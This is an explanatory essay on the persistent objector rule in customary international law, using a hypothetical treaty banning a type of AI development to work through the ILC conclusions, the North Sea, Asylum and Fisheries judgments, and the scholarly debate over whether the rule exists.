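# The persistent objector rule and states that reject an AI treaty

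## How a treaty can come to bind states that never joined it, and the exception for objectors

Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten law that arises from a general practice that states accept as law. It ordinarily binds every state, including those that had no part in making it. Under the persistent objector rule, however, a state may claim that a customary rule does not bind it if it objected clearly and consistently while the rule was forming and has kept up the objection since.

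Suppose 120 states conclude a treaty banning the development of a certain kind of AI system. One state with a large AI industry refuses to join, and its companies continue the work. At first nobody disputes its right to allow this. Fifteen years later the treaty has 160 members, and they declare that the ban has become customary international law and that the holdout is now breaking it. The holdout can answer that the ban never became custom, or that even if it did, the holdout is exempt because it has objected from the start. These answers rest on different evidence, and a careful government would prepare both.

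No court has decided a case like this, and no study appears to have applied the persistent objector rule to a treaty on AI development. Any claim about such a treaty is an inference from other disputes, most of them older and many about the sea.

### Treaties and the states outside them

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which governs how treaties operate, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning a state outside the treaty, without that state's consent. The holdout in the example may therefore refuse to join, and the treaty itself will not bind it, whether 20 other states have joined or 160.

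Under Article 38 of the same convention, the rule about third states does not prevent a treaty rule from becoming binding on an outsider as custom. The outsider is then bound by a separate rule with the same content that has developed alongside the treaty, not by the treaty itself. The two rules remain distinct even for states bound by both. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, treated customary rules as continuing to apply between states that were also bound by treaty rules of the same content. A state that left an AI treaty would therefore still be bound by a matching customary rule.

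### Practice, and acceptance as law

The usual guide to identifying customary rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The Commission is the UN's body of legal experts for codifying international law, and courts give its conclusions weight even though they are not binding. Under Conclusion 2, a customary rule exists only if there is a general practice and states accept that practice as law. This acceptance is known as *opinio juris*.

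Practice covers what states say as well as what they do, including statutes, court judgments, diplomatic notes, votes at conferences, military operations, and sometimes inaction. It counts as general only if it is widespread, representative and consistent. Not every state has to take part, and there is no minimum period, although the Commission rejects "instant custom". Occasional violations do not destroy a rule if other states treat them as violations, or if the offending state defends its conduct by claiming an exception.

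A regular practice is only usage unless states follow it out of a sense of legal obligation, called *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission gives the example of rolling out red carpets for visiting presidents, which states do regularly although nobody thinks the law requires it. A belief about what the law ought to be, with no practice behind it, is "mere aspiration". Acceptance need not be unanimous, but the Commission looks for it to be broad and representative, with little or no objection. Under Conclusion 10, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may serve as evidence that it accepts the practice as law, if the state knew of it, had the time and ability to respond, and the circumstances called for a response.

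Prohibitions, including bans on development, are hard to assess under this test because the practice that supports them consists of not doing something. *North Sea Continental Shelf* (Panagis and Tzanakopoulos, 2017), a study of the leading case on treaties and custom, quotes the lawyer Vaughan Lowe's remark that states "often do nothing, and for a wide variety of reasons". Inaction has legal meaning only if there is evidence of *opinio juris*. The abstention of a country with no advanced AI industry would therefore prove very little, since it may be abstaining because it lacks the chips. For its abstention to count, its government would have to say, in a statute, a protest or a conference speech, that it regards such development as unlawful for everybody.

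### Three ways a treaty rule can match custom

Conclusion 11 describes three relationships between a treaty rule and a customary one, and the difference lies in when the custom formed.

A treaty may codify a rule that was already custom. In the Genocide Convention of 1948, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law, which suggests they believed they were recording existing law. A treaty may also crystallize an emerging rule. Its negotiation and adoption give a definite shape to something states were already starting to do, and practice then settles around that shape. The exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources, became custom in roughly this way. In 1985 the ICJ found that state practice had made it part of customary law, before the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was in force. Finally, a treaty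 may generate a new rule, as states outside it come to follow its terms and regard them as law. The standard example is the regulations on land warfare attached to the Hague Convention of 1907. Its drafters set out to revise the laws of war, and courts later came to regard the regulations as custom.

The treaty text alone is not enough in any of these cases. The International Law Commission insists that practice and *opinio juris* must confirm the rule each time. A treaty clause declaring that the treaty restates existing law is only one piece of evidence.

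A treaty banning a type of AI development would probably have to generate a new customary rule after its adoption, unless many states had already been holding back out of a sense of legal duty before the talks began. If a rule crystallizes around the time of adoption, a state that waits for the finished text before objecting may already be late. If the rule forms afterwards, the state has longer to object, perhaps much longer, though it will not know how long.

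### North Sea Continental Shelf

The test for whether a treaty rule has become customary law comes from a dispute over the North Sea seabed. Exploration in the 1960s found plenty of oil and gas there, and the coastal states began dividing the seabed between them. Under Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf, neighbouring states should agree on a boundary. If they could not, and no "special circumstances" justified another line, the boundary would be the equidistance line, each point of which is equally far from the nearest points on the two coasts.

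Denmark and the Netherlands had joined the Convention. West Germany had signed but never ratified it, and Article 6 was bad for Germany because its coast bends inward. Equidistance lines drawn from the two ends of the coast meet a short way out and would have shut Germany off from the middle of the sea. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Germany had to accept those lines anyway. The three governments asked the ICJ to state the applicable law and agreed to draw the boundaries themselves afterwards. Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* records that the judges, by eleven votes to six, accepted neither side's theory but held that equidistance did not bind Germany.

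Denmark and the Netherlands had first argued that Germany had accepted the Convention by its behaviour. There was something in this. In a 1964 proclamation the German government had announced that it meant to ratify, and had acknowledged that the Convention expressed the development of general international law. The Court thought it far from enough. A state that could have ratified and did not should not lightly be taken to have bound itself by other means; only a "very definite, very consistent course of conduct" would do. For a state outside an AI treaty the lesson is a comfortable one. Signing without ratifying, or speaking warmly of the treaty's aims, would not by itself make the treaty binding. (Such statements can do damage in another way, by undermining a later claim to have objected.)

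The remaining argument was based on custom. The Danish and Dutch lawyers conceded that equidistance had not been custom before 1958, but argued that it had crystallized through the drafting and adoption of the Convention. The International Court of Justice (1969) checked this claim against the drafting history. The International Law Commission had discussed the continental shelf from 1950 to 1956 and for the first few years gave equidistance no special prominence. In 1953 it consulted a committee of hydrographers about boundaries in territorial waters, a much narrower belt of sea. They recommended equidistance but added that in some cases it might not lead to a fair result. The Commission then applied the idea to the shelf, with exceptions and continuing doubts. The Court concluded that a rule proposed so hesitantly and "somewhat on an experimental basis" could not have reflected or crystallized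 custom.

The judges found their view confirmed by the Convention's clause on reservations, which are declarations that let a state join a treaty while excluding part of it. States could enter reservations to Article 6 but not to Articles 1 to 3, which defined the shelf and the coastal state's rights over it. The Court wrote that custom by its nature has "equal force for all members of the international community" and that no state can exclude itself from it at will. An article that states could opt out of was therefore presumably not custom.

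This part of the reasoning now looks weak. As Panagis and Tzanakopoulos point out, echoing several of the dissenting judges, a reservation changes a state's duties under the treaty but not any parallel duty under custom. The Court conceded this a few paragraphs later, when it discussed articles on undersea cables and navigation. The Commission now treats permission to make reservations as a hint, but not proof, that a rule is not custom. Negotiators who wanted an AI treaty's ban to become custom would still be wise to forbid reservations to that ban.

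The last argument was that the Convention had generated a new customary rule since 1958. The International Court of Justice accepted that this is one of the recognized ways custom forms, but warned that the result is "not lightly to be regarded as having been attained". It then examined several requirements and found that equidistance met none of them.

The provision has to be of a "fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning that it could serve as a general rule of law. Equidistance in the abstract might qualify, but the version in Article 6 was doubtful because it applied only if states failed to agree, gave way to "special circumstances" whose meaning was still in dispute, and was open to reservations. Critics have called this test a relic of an old distinction between law-making treaties and mere contracts. Panagis and Tzanakopoulos argue that any kind of provision, however technical,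 can in principle become custom, and that the test is better read as a guide to how likely a provision is to do so. On that reading, a flat prohibition on building a defined type of AI system would be a likelier candidate than a duty to stay under a computing threshold that a committee revises every year, with exemptions by agreement, because the prohibition looks much more like a general rule.

The Court then considered participation. It suggested that very widespread and representative membership of a treaty might be enough by itself, even after a short time, if the members included the "States whose interests were specially affected". It found the Convention's membership respectable but hardly sufficient. Denmark and the Netherlands could not make up the shortfall by suggesting that many absent states had no objection to the Convention and had simply not yet ratified it. The judges observed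 that the reasons for staying out are speculative, "but the facts remain". Nuclear weapons became the subject of a serious dispute over which states count as specially affected and how far they can hold up a rule by staying out of a treaty. Panagis and Tzanakopoulos deny that any single state has a veto.

The Court then looked at state practice. The Convention had been in force for less than five years, and for less than three when the case began. So short a period did not in itself prevent a customary rule from forming, but practice during it would have to be "both extensive and virtually uniform", include that of specially affected states, and show a general recognition that a legal obligation was involved. The parties had produced some fifteen examples of boundaries drawn or planned on the equidistance principle, but the judges gave them little weight. Nearly all were lines between coasts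 facing each other across water, where equidistance divides the area evenly, rather than between neighbours side by side on the same coast, where it can distort the division badly. More than half the states involved belonged to the Convention or soon joined it, so they were presumably applying it. As for the others, there was "not a shred of evidence" that they thought the law required equidistance, and they may have chosen it because it is convenient.

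On this last point the Court relied on its predecessor's judgment in the *Lotus* case of 1927, which concerned a collision on the high seas between a French and a Turkish ship. France had argued that states rarely prosecuted foreign sailors for such accidents. The earlier court replied that even if this were true, it would show only that states had often abstained, not that they had felt obliged to. The same reasoning applies to any alleged customary prohibition. A government that has not built a type of AI system because of cost, public opinion or fear of accidents has not shown that it considers the system illegal.

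Panagis and Tzanakopoulos observe that the ICJ has seldom demanded such strict proof of *opinio juris* since its 1969 *North Sea* judgment; it often infers *opinio juris* from general practice or from the Commission's work, and some critics say the court merely asserts it. A holdout that cited *North Sea* alone to show that no custom existed would be relying on the strictest version of the test.

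The Court told the three governments to negotiate on equitable principles, and in 1971 they agreed on boundaries that gave Germany 35,600 square kilometres of seabed, including access to the centre of the North Sea. Equidistance would have given it about 24,600. Germany didn't need to plead persistent objection, because equidistance was not a customary rule. Denying that a customary rule exists is the better defence where it is available, since the states that assert the rule must prove it.

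### Why obedience by treaty members proves little

The Court set aside the practice of Convention members because the treaty itself explains why they do what it requires. Their conduct doesn't show what they would regard as their duty without the treaty. To find out whether the rule has also become custom, one has to look at how members behave towards non-members and how non-members behave. Oddly, as more states join the treaty, there is less of this practice to examine because fewer non-members remain.

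Yet a treaty that few states join is poor evidence of custom too, because the other states' absence suggests that they do not accept its rules as general law. The American lawyer Richard Baxter discussed this problem, now known as the Baxter paradox, in lectures published in 1970. If 30 states join a ban on some AI technology, the conduct of the other 160 or so could provide plenty of independent evidence of custom, but their refusal to join is already evidence against it. If 185 join, the treaty explains why they comply, so the independent evidence must come from the few states outside it, including the one whose obligations are in dispute.

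The International Law Commission gives particular value to conduct that the treaty cannot explain, such as the practice of members in relation to non-members, and of non-members in relation to anyone. It acknowledges in a footnote the difficulty that arises when a treaty creating new law attracts nearly every state. When a state outside the treaty follows its terms without giving another reason, that may be evidence of *opinio juris*. If members of an AI ban protested to a state outside it that its projects were illegal, and not only dangerous or unfriendly, the protests would also be some evidence, since the treaty gives members no legal claim against an outsider. Trade restrictions would be more ambiguous, because states often restrict trade for reasons unrelated to law.

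Courts have sometimes found that a treaty became custom despite the paradox. In 2003 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral tribunal set up after the war between the two countries, held that the nearly universal acceptance of the 1949 Geneva Conventions supported the view that they had largely become custom. Both governments agreed that they had, which made the finding easier. The ICJ has also suggested that very wide membership might be enough, which is hard to reconcile with its dismissal of members' conduct as evidence of custom. Panagis and Tzanakopoulos think these problems have caused more trouble in theory than in practice, and that is probably right for treaties that meet little opposition. A powerful state determined to stay out would contest the evidence, and the paradox would be one of its lawyers' first arguments.

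### The exception for objectors

If the members nevertheless prove that the ban is custom, the holdout can still invoke the persistent objector rule in Conclusion 15. If a state objected to a customary rule while it was still forming, and has kept up the objection since, the customary rule is "not opposable to the State concerned". This means that other states cannot rely on it against that state, though it still binds everybody else. The objection has to be "clearly expressed, made known to other States, and maintained persistently".

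The exception fits awkwardly with the passage in *North Sea* about custom having equal force for all. The Commission quotes that passage at the start of its commentary, then allows the exception under "stringent requirements". A state has to object while the law is still unsettled. Once a tribunal has found that the customary rule exists, the state also has to prove that it qualifies as a persistent objector.

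A state that objects may be trying to stop the rule from forming, to keep it from applying to itself, or both. The Commission gives the example of states that resisted the spread of the territorial sea to twelve miles. They may have hoped to keep three, four or six miles as the general limit, but in any event they did not want wider limits enforced against them. If enough states object, the rule lacks general acceptance and does not form, so no state needs an exemption. The persistent objector rule therefore matters mainly to states that object alone or nearly alone.

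The Commission left open whether the persistent objector rule applies to peremptory norms, from which international law allows no departure. A minority of its members, like a number of scholars, doubted that the rule has enough support in practice to count as law. There is case law on both points.

In *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, James Green accepts that the rule exists but adds that states seldom use it. Green, a professor of international law, spent six years studying how governments have invoked the rule and how other governments responded. He divides it into five criteria: objection, persistence, consistency, timeliness, and maintenance of the objection after the new rule has become binding custom. The Commission's text covers all five more briefly.

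#### Open objection

The state has to object in a way that reaches other states. A memorandum that stays inside the foreign ministry is useless, because other states can't respond to it or plan around it. The objection needs no particular form. Both Green and the Commission hold that words alone are enough, so a state need not do what it claims the right to do. Green cites the United Kingdom, which used statements to object to the ban on belligerent reprisals against civilians (attacks on an enemy's civilians in response to the enemy's violations of the laws of war). By analogy, a government could preserve its freedom to develop a forbidden type of AI system without ever building one.

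It is less clear whether a state can object through conduct alone. Green concludes from the way states have reacted to one another's claims that contrary conduct can strengthen an objection made in words but cannot replace it. The Commission's commentary is ambiguous. It says that a verbal objection suffices "as opposed to physical action", which might mean that action does not count or might only explain what "verbal" means. Elsewhere it describes a state as objecting by "arguing against it or engaging in an alternative practice", which suggests that conduct could be enough.

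Green's view is the safer one to plan by, and it is well founded, because conduct contrary to an emerging rule might express a legal position, but it might also reflect indifference or be a violation that the state would rather not discuss. On this view, a country whose laboratories carried on while its diplomats avoided the subject would not have objected. Refusing to join the treaty might not count as an objection either. States stay out of treaties for many reasons, as the ICJ remarked in 1969, and the Commission requires a state to be unambiguous that it does not accept the emerging rule or intends not to be bound by it. A state could make its position on custom clear by saying "We do not accept that international law prohibits this, and we will not accept such a rule if it emerges", whereas "We will not sign this treaty" leaves that position open.

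#### Persistence

One objection, or a few isolated ones, is not enough to exempt a state. Green notes that this is hard to explain if the exemption exists to protect a state's consent, since a single clear refusal would show that the state does not consent. He justifies the requirement on practical grounds. Repeated objections show whether the state is serious enough to accept the diplomatic consequences, and they keep other governments informed of its position.

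How often a state must object depends on the circumstances, and neither Green nor the International Law Commission gives a number. The Commission says a state should restate its objection whenever silence might reasonably lead others to conclude that it had given up the objection, but that states cannot be expected to react on every occasion, especially when their position is already well known. Green advises dissenting states to object as often as possible.

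#### Consistency

To be exempt from a rule, a state must object consistently as well as persistently. A state that objected nine times and endorsed the rule on the tenth occasion would have been persistent, but it would not qualify for the exception. Green would have liked the text of Conclusion 15 to state the consistency requirement explicitly. The Commission's drafting committee took the word "persistently" to cover both requirements, and the commentary requires that repeated objections be "consistent overall", without significant contradictions.

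In practice the standard may be stricter than that phrase suggests. Green finds that even one explicit statement contradicting the objection appears to defeat it, and gives Turkey's position on anti-personnel landmines as his example. Silence can also defeat an objection when other states would reasonably have expected a protest. An earlier version of the commentary, adopted in 2016, gave the example of a conference, attended by the objecting state, at which others reaffirm the rule. The Commission left this example out of the final text in 2018, but an objector that stays silent at such a conference still clearly takes a risk. The record does not always have to be perfect, and Green mentions American objections to a ban on using herbicides in war as an imperfect record that was good enough.

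For AI this may be the hardest of the criteria to meet. Governments talk about AI often and in many forums, through leaders, ministries and delegations that do not always coordinate, and they readily sign declarations about safety. A state that wanted to reserve its position on a ban would have to check each of those texts for language that could later be read as accepting the ban, and enter a disclaimer wherever it found any. The Commission's general guidance on state practice offers some protection, because it gives more weight to considered statements than to casual ones, and to senior figures than to junior officials. But a president's signature on a communiqué would be difficult to discount, since it is a considered act by a senior figure.

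#### Timeliness

To be exempt, a state must begin objecting before the rule becomes custom. A state that first objects afterwards is a subsequent objector, and the rule binds it like any other state. The Commission says "there is no such thing as a subsequent objector rule". A few scholars, among them Curtis Bradley and Mitu Gulati, have argued that states should be able to withdraw from custom somewhat as they withdraw from treaties. Green counts them as a small minority and finds that state practice supports the traditional position. He also thinks the policy behind it is sound. If states could leave settled rules whenever the rules became inconvenient, custom would offer little stability.

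It is hard to know when a customary rule has crystallized. A treaty enters into force on a known date, but custom forms gradually, and a court usually identifies it years later. A state may believe it is objecting to a proposed rule when it is already breaking an existing one, and the Commission concedes that it can be hard to tell an objection from a violation. Green warns that even a vigilant state may find that it objected too late. He attributes this to the general uncertainty about how custom forms, not to a defect in the persistent objector rule itself, but the objector still bears the consequences. The Commission therefore advises states to object as early as possible.

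For AI, that moment might come well before any treaty existed, when states first began to describe a prohibition as something the law required or soon would. A government that stayed silent during the early resolutions and draft texts, expecting them to lead nowhere, would risk a rule having formed by the time it spoke. A country with no AI industry has little reason to object to a ban while the ban is forming. If it built an industry twenty years later and then objected, it would be a subsequent objector, however strong its new interest.

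#### Maintenance after the rule has formed

A state keeps its exemption only if it goes on objecting, persistently and consistently, after the rule has become binding on everyone else. Green says scholars sometimes overlook this requirement, but he considers it important because it tends to bring exempt states back under the general rule over time. He cites Mauritania, which gave up its earlier position on female genital mutilation.

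A state can abandon its objection expressly or by conduct. In either case it "becomes bound by the rule", in the Commission's words, and it cannot validly object again, because a new objection would come after the rule had formed and so fail the timeliness requirement. In a holdout with competitive elections, one government could therefore permanently give up an objection that a later government wants to maintain. If one administration objected to an AI ban for ten years and its successor declared that the ban was the law and that the country would respect it, then on the Commission's account the next administration could not resume the objection.

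## The Asylum and Fisheries judgments and the dispute over whether the rule exists

The persistent objector rule has little support in the case law of the ICJ. Its supporters usually cite one sentence from each of two judgments, Asylum (1950) and Fisheries (1951). In both cases the judges had already found that the alleged customary rule did not exist, so neither state needed an exemption from it. Scholars still disagree about how much legal authority those sentences have, and about whether governments have used the persistent objector rule enough for it to count as law.

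### Asylum

In October 1948 a military rebellion broke out in Peru and collapsed the same day. The government blamed the American People's Revolutionary Alliance, outlawed the party, and opened proceedings against its leader, Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre. He hid for three months, then took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima on 3 January 1949. Colombia declared him a political refugee and asked Peru to let him leave the country safely, but Peru refused.

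In the International Court of Justice's *Asylum Case (Colombia / Peru)* (1950), the main question was who decides whether a fugitive is a common criminal or a political offender, whom an embassy may shelter. Colombia claimed that the state granting asylum could decide this alone and that its decision bound Peru. It relied first on treaties. The Bolivarian Agreement of 1911 and the Havana Convention of 1928, both in force between the two countries, gave no state such a power. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 did, but Peru had not ratified it.

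Colombia then argued that the power existed in a regional custom of Latin American states. The judges required it to prove a "constant and uniform usage" that embassies exercised as a right and host governments respected as a duty. Colombia cited extradition treaties, which the judges thought irrelevant, and the Montevideo Convention, which no more than eleven states had ratified. It also listed many cases in which governments had respected asylum in an embassy. The judges found these cases too contradictory, and too influenced by political expediency, to show a rule.

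That was enough to defeat the argument from custom. The judges added that even if some Latin American states had such a custom, Colombia could not invoke it against Peru, which had "repudiated it by refraining from ratifying the Montevideo Conventions of 1933 and 1939".

Read literally, the *Asylum* judgment is very generous to holdout states, because Peru's only objection was not ratifying two treaties. The International Law Commission and Green both ask for much more. The International Court of Justice probably accepted so little because the alleged custom was regional. It required Colombia to prove that the custom had become binding on Peru in particular, whereas a general custom binds a state without proof that the state accepted it. A government that cited *Asylum* to show that rejecting an AI treaty was a sufficient objection would be applying the case too broadly.

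The Court was also lenient about Peru's record. In October 1948 the Peruvian foreign ministry had published communiqués that contradicted Peru's later argument, and a 1937 Colombian report contradicted Colombia's. The Court did not give decisive importance to any of these documents.

### Fisheries

British fishermen stayed out of Norwegian coastal waters for nearly three centuries after the King of Denmark and Norway complained about them in the early 1600s. They returned in 1906 and were soon using powerful trawlers, one of which Norway seized in 1911. In 1935 Norway issued a decree reserving a zone along its coast north of the Arctic Circle for its own fishermen. When Norway began to enforce the decree strictly in 1948 and arrested many British trawlers, the United Kingdom brought a case against it.

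The two governments agreed that Norway's territorial waters were four miles wide but disagreed about the baseline, the line from which that width is measured. Deep fjords cut into Norway's coast, and about 120,000 islands, islets and rocks, by Norway's estimate, lie along much of it. Norway had drawn straight lines, one of them 38.6 sea miles long, between the outermost points and treated everything on the landward side as its own. The United Kingdom argued that the baseline had to follow the low-water mark except across bays, and that general international law limited lines across bays to ten miles. It accepted longer lines across Norway's true bays, but only as an exception based on long use.

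In *Fisheries (United Kingdom v. Norway)* (1951), the International Court of Justice found that the ten-mile limit "has not acquired the authority of a general rule of international law". Some states had adopted the limit in their laws and treaties, and arbitrators had applied it between those states, but other states used different limits. In the sentence that textbooks quote, the Court added that the ten-mile rule in any event "would appear to be inapplicable" to Norway, because "she has always opposed any attempt to apply it to the Norwegian coast".

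Norway won on other grounds. The judges found its method of straight lines lawful by ten votes to two, and approved the lines themselves by eight to four. They reasoned that general law lets a state adapt its baselines to an unusual coast, provided the lines follow the coast's general direction. They also relied on the fact that no state had opposed Norway's system, which it had applied since 1869. The United Kingdom did not formally protest until July 1933. It pleaded that it had not known of the system, but the judges did not believe that a maritime power with such an interest in North Sea fishing could have missed the 1869 decree, which France had immediately asked Norway to explain. They held that Britain's "prolonged abstention", together with the general toleration of other states, would in any case have entitled Norway to enforce its lines against British ships.

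Norway had not asked for an exemption. Its counsel told the Court that Norway invoked history to justify how it applied the general law, not to claim "exceptional rights".

### What the two sentences are worth

Both sentences are *obiter dicta*, remarks that a judgment does not need for its result, since without them the same party would have won for the same reasons. Patrick Dumberry, a Canadian lawyer who criticizes the whole concept in *Incoherent and Ineffective* (2010), regards *Fisheries* as the only ICJ decision to deal with persistent objection to general custom, and its sentence on the subject as a mere dictum. Maurice Mendelson and Olufemi Elias, who defend the rule, reply that international law has no doctrine of binding precedent, so the label matters less than it would in an English court. That is true, but one hedged sentence with no authority behind it is still weak evidence.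 Ted Stein, an American scholar, observed that even the British and Norwegian pleadings on this point cited only a few writers and no examples of state practice.

Ian Brownlie, who introduced the term "persistent objector" in a 1966 textbook, understood *Fisheries* differently. According to Elias, in *Some Remarks on the Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law*, Brownlie's discussion shows that the Court treated Norway as a state that had objected late and succeeded because other states acquiesced. The judgment only partly supports this reading. The judges did spend pages on other states' toleration and only one sentence on Norway's opposition. But the toleration concerned Norway's straight lines, while the opposition concerned the ten-mile limit, and the judges did not say that Norway had been late to oppose that limit.

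The difference would matter to a state outside an AI treaty. Under the Commission's Conclusion 15, an objection made in time is effective even if every other government protests, whereas a claim based on acquiescence fails if other governments protest promptly. If treaty members denounced the holdout's projects as unlawful from the beginning, the holdout could not use the long reasoning in *Fisheries* and could rely only on the single sentence about objection.

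*Fisheries* is more helpful to objectors on consistency. The United Kingdom produced Norwegian documents from 1906 to 1908 that seemed to depart from the straight-line system. The International Court of Justice thought that "too much importance need not be attached" to a few contradictions over so long a period, and refused to infer from some words in a single diplomatic note that Norway had abandoned its position. The analogy is imperfect because the documents concerned Norway's own system, not its opposition to the ten-mile limit. An objector can still cite the judgment against Green's finding that one contrary statement can defeat an objection.

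Both sides have also cited the *North Sea* judgment of 1969 in support. The French scholar Prosper Weil inferred from it that if equidistance had been custom, it would have bound West Germany despite Germany's opposition. Judge Sørensen, dissenting, wrote that Germany had failed to object at a decisive stage, which suggests he thought a timely objection would have exempted it. The majority found no customary rule of equidistance, so it did not discuss whether an objecting state would be bound.

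Some supporters look for older authority. Aviv Yeini, in *The Persistent Objector Doctrine* (2022), traces the idea to the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, who argued in 1721 that a nation is not bound by a consensus of all the others. In 1903 the umpire of a German-Venezuelan claims commission wrote that any nation may dissent from a rule that all the others accept, although he held Venezuela to the rule in question because it had accepted the rule earlier. Green thinks it is a stretch to find the modern rule in the eighteenth-century writers, because they required neither persistence nor consistency. Aviv Yeini answers that legal doctrines naturally develop. The old texts are evidence against the Indian scholar B. S. Chimni's claim that the rule is a recent invention that served Western capitalist powers after the Cold War began. But Bynkershoek would have let a state leave an established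 custom merely by announcing it, which the International Law Commission rejects.

### How often states have used the rule

If the two judgments are weak support, the rule has to rest on what governments have said and done. Anthony D'Amato, an American specialist on custom, wrote in *Groundwork for International Law* (2014) that the rule "has never been invoked in state practice". In his Hague lectures, *The Formation of Customary International Law* (1998), Mendelson had reported "quite a wealth of state practice" supporting the rule and thought other scholars had not looked hard enough.

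Green, who examined the evidence closely, takes a position between D'Amato's and the International Law Commission's. He calls D'Amato's claim demonstrably wrong because states have invoked the rule, other states have recognized the resulting exemptions, and use has increased this century. But he concedes that states do not use the rule "all that much", and he thinks the Commission went slightly too far in 2016 when it described the rule as "quite frequently invoked and recognized".

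One clear instance is enough to refute D'Amato. In 2005 Vietnamese nationals were suing American chemical companies in New York over Agent Orange, a herbicide US forces sprayed during the Vietnam War. The US government told the court that custom had not prohibited the use of such herbicides and that, even if it had, the United States was not bound because it was a persistent objector. Governments tend to plead these two points together, which makes the practice hard to count, because if the first succeeds, nobody rules on the second.

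Scholars disagree partly because they count different things. Governments have claimed the exemption a moderate number of times, but they have far less often kept it for long against a rule that nearly everyone else accepted. The most serious criticism of the persistent objector rule starts from how rarely this has happened.

### Charney, Stein and the objectors who gave way

In 1985, Jonathan Charney published *The Persistent Objector Rule and the Development of Customary International Law* and Ted Stein published *The Approach of the Different Drummer*. Both articles began from the puzzle that nearly every textbook taught the rule but hardly anyone could give an example of it being applied.

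Charney examined the most likely examples and found that the objectors had usually lost. For decades the great maritime powers had insisted on narrow coastal waters. When other Pacific states began to claim exclusive fishing zones of twelve miles in the 1960s, Japan refused to recognize them and signed fishing agreements that were deliberately ambiguous about whether the zones were legal. It eventually accepted those zones and much larger ones. Since 1938, Western governments had demanded "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation whenever a state expropriated foreign property. In Charney's view, their objections to less generous standards did not stop those standards from developing or other states from applying them to Western investors. He concluded that nobody had cited a case in which an objector "effectively maintained its status after the rule became well accepted".

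He thought the rule's real function was to give objectors bargaining power while a custom was still forming. A state that threatens to stay outside a new rule may win concessions on its content. Once the custom has settled, the pressure to conform is too strong, and the objector gives in.

Elias thought the same examples proved less than Charney supposed. While Japan objected, coastal states had to bargain with it for restraint in waters they claimed as their own, and it came under the new rules only when it stopped objecting. The United States refused to accept coastal states' control over migratory tuna and imposed trade embargoes on states that enforced that control. In 1987 the United States signed a treaty with twelve Pacific island states that opened parts of ten million square miles of ocean to its tuna boats. Elias argued that states were so divided on compensation that there was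 no general rule to object to. He conceded one case to the sceptics, South Africa's failure to exempt itself from the prohibition of apartheid.

These replies show that objecting can benefit a state, which Charney did not deny. They do not include the example he asked for, a state that permanently stayed outside a settled rule. In the tuna dispute, it is also hard to separate the effect of the American legal position from the effect of American market power.

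Several of the rule's supporters, among them Michael Akehurst and Weil, acknowledged that states seldom maintain their objections. The Polish scholar Karol Wolfke answered that this does not refute the rule. In his view, states give way for reasons outside the law, because one state can hardly resist the general movement of international relations in the long run, and a right does not disappear because its holders find it too difficult to exercise. This seems legally correct, but a government that expected to rely on a legal exemption to develop a prohibited kind of AI for decades would find little encouragement in the experience of past objectors.

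Stein was less hostile to the rule than Charney and reserved judgment on whether it existed. He thought it was rarely used because states had once had few occasions to object. In the classical period custom formed slowly from scattered acts, and a government might not notice a new rule until it was already law. By the 1980s states were making much of their law at conferences and in UN bodies, where a proposed rule had a text and a date. Stein wrote that earlier states had not had available "a vote, an explanation of position, a refusal to ratify". He expected objections to become more direct and more frequent, which roughly matches the increase Green found. An AI ban would presumably emerge from drafts and votes of this kind, so a state that opposed it would have many chances to object and would find it hard to excuse a failure to do so.

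### The argument from consent

The usual justification for the rule is that international law binds states because they consent to it. States consent to a treaty by ratifying it. For customary law, the theory treats silence as consent, so a state that objects in time has withheld consent. Stein called the persistent objector rule the clearest expression of this theory in the accepted doctrine of sources.

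Charney argued that the persistent objector rule is redundant if custom rests on consent and wrong if it does not. If custom rests on consent, a state that dissents from a customary rule is free of it whether it objects once or a hundred times, so persistence is irrelevant. If custom rests on something else, the customary rule binds the dissenter however often it objects. Charney took the second view, and held that the "societal context" makes law binding.

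The requirement of persistence fits badly with consent, as Green notes, and the treatment of new states is harder still to explain. If consent were the foundation, a new state could choose which existing customs to accept. Instead, it is bound by all of them, although it had no chance to object. The United Kingdom took this position in its *Fisheries* pleadings, and in 1986 a chamber of the ICJ applied the customary principle on colonial boundaries to Burkina Faso and Mali from the moment of their independence.

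Elias thinks Charney's choice is too stark. Consent may be only one ingredient of custom, and the "societal context" consists largely of some states' consent weighed against other states' dissent. On this view, a single objection might count for something and still not be enough. This makes the rule consistent, but it does not explain why the law should draw the line where it does.

Dumberry criticizes the logic of the persistent objector rule on another ground, arguing that a rule from which a state may dissent is not custom at all and that there is "no possible middle ground". He assumes that a custom must bind every state without exception, which is the point in dispute. Aviv Yeini replies that Dumberry overlooks the difference between an ordinary objector, which exempts only itself, and a group of specially affected states, whose opposition can stop a custom from forming for anyone.

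Green abandons consent as the explanation for the rule and defends the rule by its effects. It gives powerful states a lawful way to opt out of a rule they would otherwise break. It also lets the majority go ahead without waiting for the last dissenter, and gives the dissenter time to adjust. Aviv Yeini finds the first two the most convincing of Green's eight benefits. They fit the rule's strict conditions much better than consent does, because a demanding test keeps exemptions rare. But these benefits show only that the rule would be useful, and whether it is law depends on whether states accept it.

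### The Commission's debates and the governments' replies

A sceptical minority on the International Law Commission, including Murase, Caflisch, Kamto and Petrič, expressed doubts about the rule in the debates of 2015 and 2016. Caflisch and Gómez-Robledo were willing to call it only a "theory", and others preferred "concept" or "doctrine". The Commission settled on the heading "Persistent objector", which avoids the word "rule", although Green notes that its commentary uses "persistent objector rule" repeatedly.

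Some members of the International Law Commission also thought the subject out of place, because the project was about how to identify custom and an exemption concerns how custom applies. Michael Wood, who led the work, answered that judges looking for customary rules might well face the question and would need guidance. When the Commission returned to the text in 2018, Šturma still had doubts. He feared that the persistent objector rule, taken seriously, would make peremptory norms virtually impossible. But he believed it had enough support for ordinary customs, and was ready to join a consensus if the text left the question of peremptory norms aside.

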